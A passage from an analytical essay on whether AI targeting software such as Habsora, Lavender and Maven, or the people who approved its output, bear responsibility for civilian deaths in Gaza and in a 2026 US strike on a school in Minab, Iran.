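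AI error is easier to find as an explanation in coverage of the Iran war. On 28 February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A headline in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) blamed the mistake on the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also lists outdated intelligence and a gutted civilian-protection office among the causes, so its headline blamed AI for more than the article did. Newsweek's headline in November was *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

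The Israeli army does not rely much on this explanation in public. It says that an analyst independently examines whatever its software suggests. If that is true, a malfunction can kill someone only if a person also fails to catch it.

### "It's not a mistake"

Abraham used the quotation as a rebuttal on Democracy Now! the day after publishing it, saying that the army's target files record how many civilians are likely to die, "so, again, it's not a mistake", and then paraphrasing the source's example. But Abraham was answering Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, who had said that Israel could defeat Hamas "while minimizing harm to innocent men, women and children". Nobody in the interview had suggested that an AI had malfunctioned. Abraham criticized the software for working fast enough to keep the bombing going.

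Four months later the quotation appeared in an argument about AI and blame. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Where’s Daddy?’* (2024), the columnist Will Bunch set it beside the reported error rate of Lavender, the system that lists suspected militants. Bunch attacked the "fantasy that we can escape moral culpability" by handing life-or-death decisions to a machine. Yet he also treated the machine as a culprit when he described Lavender "issuing death warrants for toddlers", and he wondered whether AI had played a part in the Israeli strike that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers that month.

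The quotation may also have reached the International Court of Justice, where South Africa filed a genocide case against Israel in December 2023. Abraham wrote in *One target at a time*, an essay reprinted by the French academics' association AURDIP, that South Africa "relied in part" on the November report. Abraham did not say that South Africa quoted this passage, and it could have relied on other parts of the report, such as the account of strikes on family homes. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, writing about the court proceedings, singled out the report for what it revealed about Habsora.

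In a genocide case, the quotation would help both sides. It undercuts any defence that the deaths were accidents, but it also supports the argument that the army had a military motive, since the source said the girl died so that the army could hit another target. Abraham's essay describes a university lecturer in Israel who argued that such military aims rule out the "intent to destroy" a group that the Genocide Convention requires. Many of the soldiers Abraham interviewed reasoned similarly. They admitted that they might have committed crimes, but thought they were not murderers because each strike had an objective. Abraham answers that military aims and an intent to destroy can coexist, and that a campaign can destroy a people through thousands of strikes that each have a stated target.

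### An alibi or a cause?

The Israeli historian Adam Raz argued against the AI-error explanation in April 2026. He noted that Habsora only proposed sites, and that people had to approve each one before it became a target. According to Raz, they approved thousands within seconds. He concluded that these people made the decisions and that the machine served as their alibi.

The army agrees with Raz about the first two steps, but the speed of approval is more doubtful. The well-known figure of 20 seconds comes from accounts of how officers checked the men on Lavender's list, and the Washington Post reported much longer vetting times. Raz's conclusion does not depend on the speed, because an officer who spent five hours on a file would be even more clearly responsible for approving it. Very quick approval makes the software matter more, since an officer who barely looks at a file will pass on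 nearly all of the software's mistakes.

Raz also reported that in February 2024 an army spokeswoman said a malfunctioning AI cannot be judged under international law. Raz called this legally absurd, and it is, because the law judges the people and states that use a weapon or tool. A commander who relied on a faulty program would have to answer for what they knew about it and what they checked.

Still, the remark points to a real gap in the law. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, a commentary on Minab, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) explains that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, and that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. An army therefore has a good reason to call civilian deaths errors, whether or not a computer was involved. The source's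 account is damaging because it describes officers who knowingly accepted those deaths.

In an essay in the same volume as Raz's, Sebastian Ben Daniel argues that killing on this scale was impossible without AI, so blaming people does not clear the technology of blame. There is good evidence that the software mattered. Abraham's sources said that in the 50-day war of 2014 the army ran out of targets after about three weeks. In 2023, by the army's own account, its targets division produced 12,000 targets, about twice as many as the army had bombed in the entire 2014 war. One source who had worked there said the division judged its staff by the number of targets they produced, not by the quality of those targets.

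"Impossible" is probably too strong. The army did not always need a new target to bomb. In May 2021 it tried to lure Hamas fighters into their tunnels and bomb them there. The fighters stayed out and the army bombed the tunnels anyway, according to *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a February 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine. Many of the sites it hit in the first days of the 2023 war were power targets, which an army can find on a map.

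Raz and Ben Daniel can both be right. The number of civilians killed in a bombing campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed in each. Software that proposes targets raises the number of strikes, and a higher ceiling on civilian deaths allows more deaths in each one. The source was talking about the deaths in a single home. Habsora could have increased the number of such strikes across Gaza without making an error, so AI can be a cause of the killing even where the AI-error explanation is false.

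### Four ways an air strike kills civilians

Civilians may die in a strike because someone wrongly identified the target. The army may also identify the target correctly but miscount the people nearby, or count them correctly and attack anyway. Or the crew may drop the wrong weapon, or one that misses. The source described only the third case, in which the army counts correctly and accepts the deaths.

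Lavender is the best-documented source of wrong identifications. Bunch gives the examples of a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a member's phone number. According to +972's April 2024 investigation, the army checked a sample of Lavender's results and found them 90% accurate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites reports that Lavender marked 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. The army did not necessarily bomb everyone on the list, and checks may have removed some names, so this figure is not a death toll.

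The 10% is the share of people on Lavender's list who were wrongly flagged. If Lavender had wrongly flagged a tenth of Gaza's civilians, the list would have had more than 200,000 names. The figure also depends on whom the army counted as correctly flagged. The Conversation, which publishes academics writing for the public, noted reports that the army had widened its criteria to include lower-ranking personnel and accepted weaker evidence. Opinio Juris gives a hypothetical version of such criteria: male, of fighting age and connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. A program could apply that definition perfectly and still list the cousin of a Hamas clerk, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the definition.

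Using the list was a human decision too. The army reportedly knew the error rate and considered it tolerable. Other systems may have been less accurate. The National reported that the army routinely ran some of them at confidence levels as low as 80%, so a person who barely met that threshold could have had a one in five chance of being the wrong target. Opinio Juris argues that killing someone solely on the output of a crude model would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia similarly blames any failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". Sylvia adds that there was no sign that the army fed strike results back into its models, without which a model repeats its errors indefinitely.

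Sylvia's "solely" goes further than the evidence. The officers accepted a 10% error rate, but they did not choose which people would be wrongly listed. If one of those people was killed, the software's mistake was part of the reason, and a more accurate program might have spared him and his family.

In an invented example, the army bombs the homes of 100 men on a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike kills the man and five relatives. The strikes kill 510 civilians: 500 relatives and the 10 men who were not militants. With a perfect list, the army would have bombed only 90 homes and killed 450 civilians. The errors account for 60 of the 510 civilian deaths, about 12%. The other 88% would have died even if the software had made no errors, because the army had decided to bomb militants at home with their families. This assumes that the army would not have bombed 10 other homes instead.

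Of the 500 relatives, 50 died because the army was trying to kill a man who was not a militant. If one of them was a three-year-old girl, the source's sentence would still describe the officer's decision. The officer accepted her death in order to kill the man, but wrongly believed he was a militant.

Software could also miscount people, and Fortune reported, citing +972's sources, that some systems often did. In 2024, before the Times reported how the army was producing the estimates, Sylvia saw no reason to doubt them, given how much intelligence Israel had on Gaza.

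### Mistakes the army and its officers admitted

"Nothing happens by accident" is false if it covers every civilian death in the war. On 24 December 2023 an air strike on the Maghazi refugee camp in central Gaza killed 68 people, according to the Hamas-run health authorities. The Times of Israel (2023) reported that a military official blamed the choice of bomb, which "did not match the nature of the attack" and caused extensive, avoidable collateral damage. The army said it had aimed at several Hamas operatives in two adjacent places and had also hit other buildings. It said it regretted the harm to civilians, which it called "unexpected".

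The source could not have known about the Maghazi strike, which happened more than three weeks after the quotation appeared. The army also has an interest in calling such deaths unexpected. But the official's account was embarrassing enough to be credible, and in it someone chose or loaded the wrong bomb, with no involvement of AI. The case is evidence against the claim that "nothing" happens by accident, but it doesn't support the AI-error explanation.

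Deaths from an unsuitable bomb can also result from policy rather than accident, as when neighbours died because the army had chosen the bomb to save money. The Lavender investigation, which the AI Incident Database reprints, reported that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants. These bombs can bring down a whole building. One intelligence officer explained, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people."

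The bombing of Israeli hostages is harder to reconcile with the source's claim, because the army had every reason not to kill them. +972's February 2025 investigation drew on interviews with 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. In the first two weeks of the war, the army bombed dozens of homes of men suspected of kidnapping Israelis, often without knowing whether hostages were inside. "Mistakes definitely happened, and we bombed hostages," one source said. Another insisted that nobody had knowingly bombed them. If the army did not know whether Israelis were in those homes, it could not have known exactly who was in every home in Gaza.

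Yet these mistakes were unusual, because officers did not have to rule out the presence of hostages before a strike. Six sources said that for at least the first six months, the rules allowed a strike as long as there was no positive sign of a hostage at the site. On 10 November 2023 the army bombed a tunnel to kill Ahmed Ghandour, a Hamas brigade commander, and three hostages suffocated. The army told their families that it had not known they were there. Three security sources told +972 that ambiguous intelligence had suggested hostages might be nearby. One of them thought planners had taken this to mean bodies.

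Somebody decided that officers need not be sure, although nobody decided that those three men should die. Something similar had happened in May 2021, when air force professionals warned that bombing tunnels under Gaza City might bring down the buildings above, and said they did not fully understand what would happen. The army went ahead, several residential buildings collapsed and 44 civilians died. Deaths like these fall between the source's two options. The army knew about the danger, so they were not simply accidents, but it had not decided to accept a known number of deaths in exchange for the strike.

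### The school in Minab

The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It came closer to a pure case of mistaken identity than anything the source described. CCTV (2026), China's state broadcaster, summarised American press reports of 19 September on what Pentagon investigators had found. The US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

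Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If Palantir is right about what the software was for, Maven did not malfunction. The staff relied on it for a check it did not perform, and the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it.

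*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published within a month of the strike, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the attack as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Crootof thought bad data was the likely cause and warned against blaming the technology, even if investigators confirmed that AI had played a part. Misidentification is much older than these systems, and Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that it caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon hired about 166 people from 2022 to reduce such harm, but eliminated their positions under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth.

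Nothing in these accounts suggests that an officer expected the Minab strike to kill more than a hundred children and approved it anyway. The source's account of the girl in Gaza therefore does not apply to Minab, even though people made the decisions in both places. The source said the army knew about the girl, whereas the planners of the Minab strike, as far as the press reports show, did not know there was a school.

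The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so the explanation that blames over-reliance on AI comes from officials describing an unpublished review. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the US military had put off an intelligence review of the strike. The Associated Press found that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.
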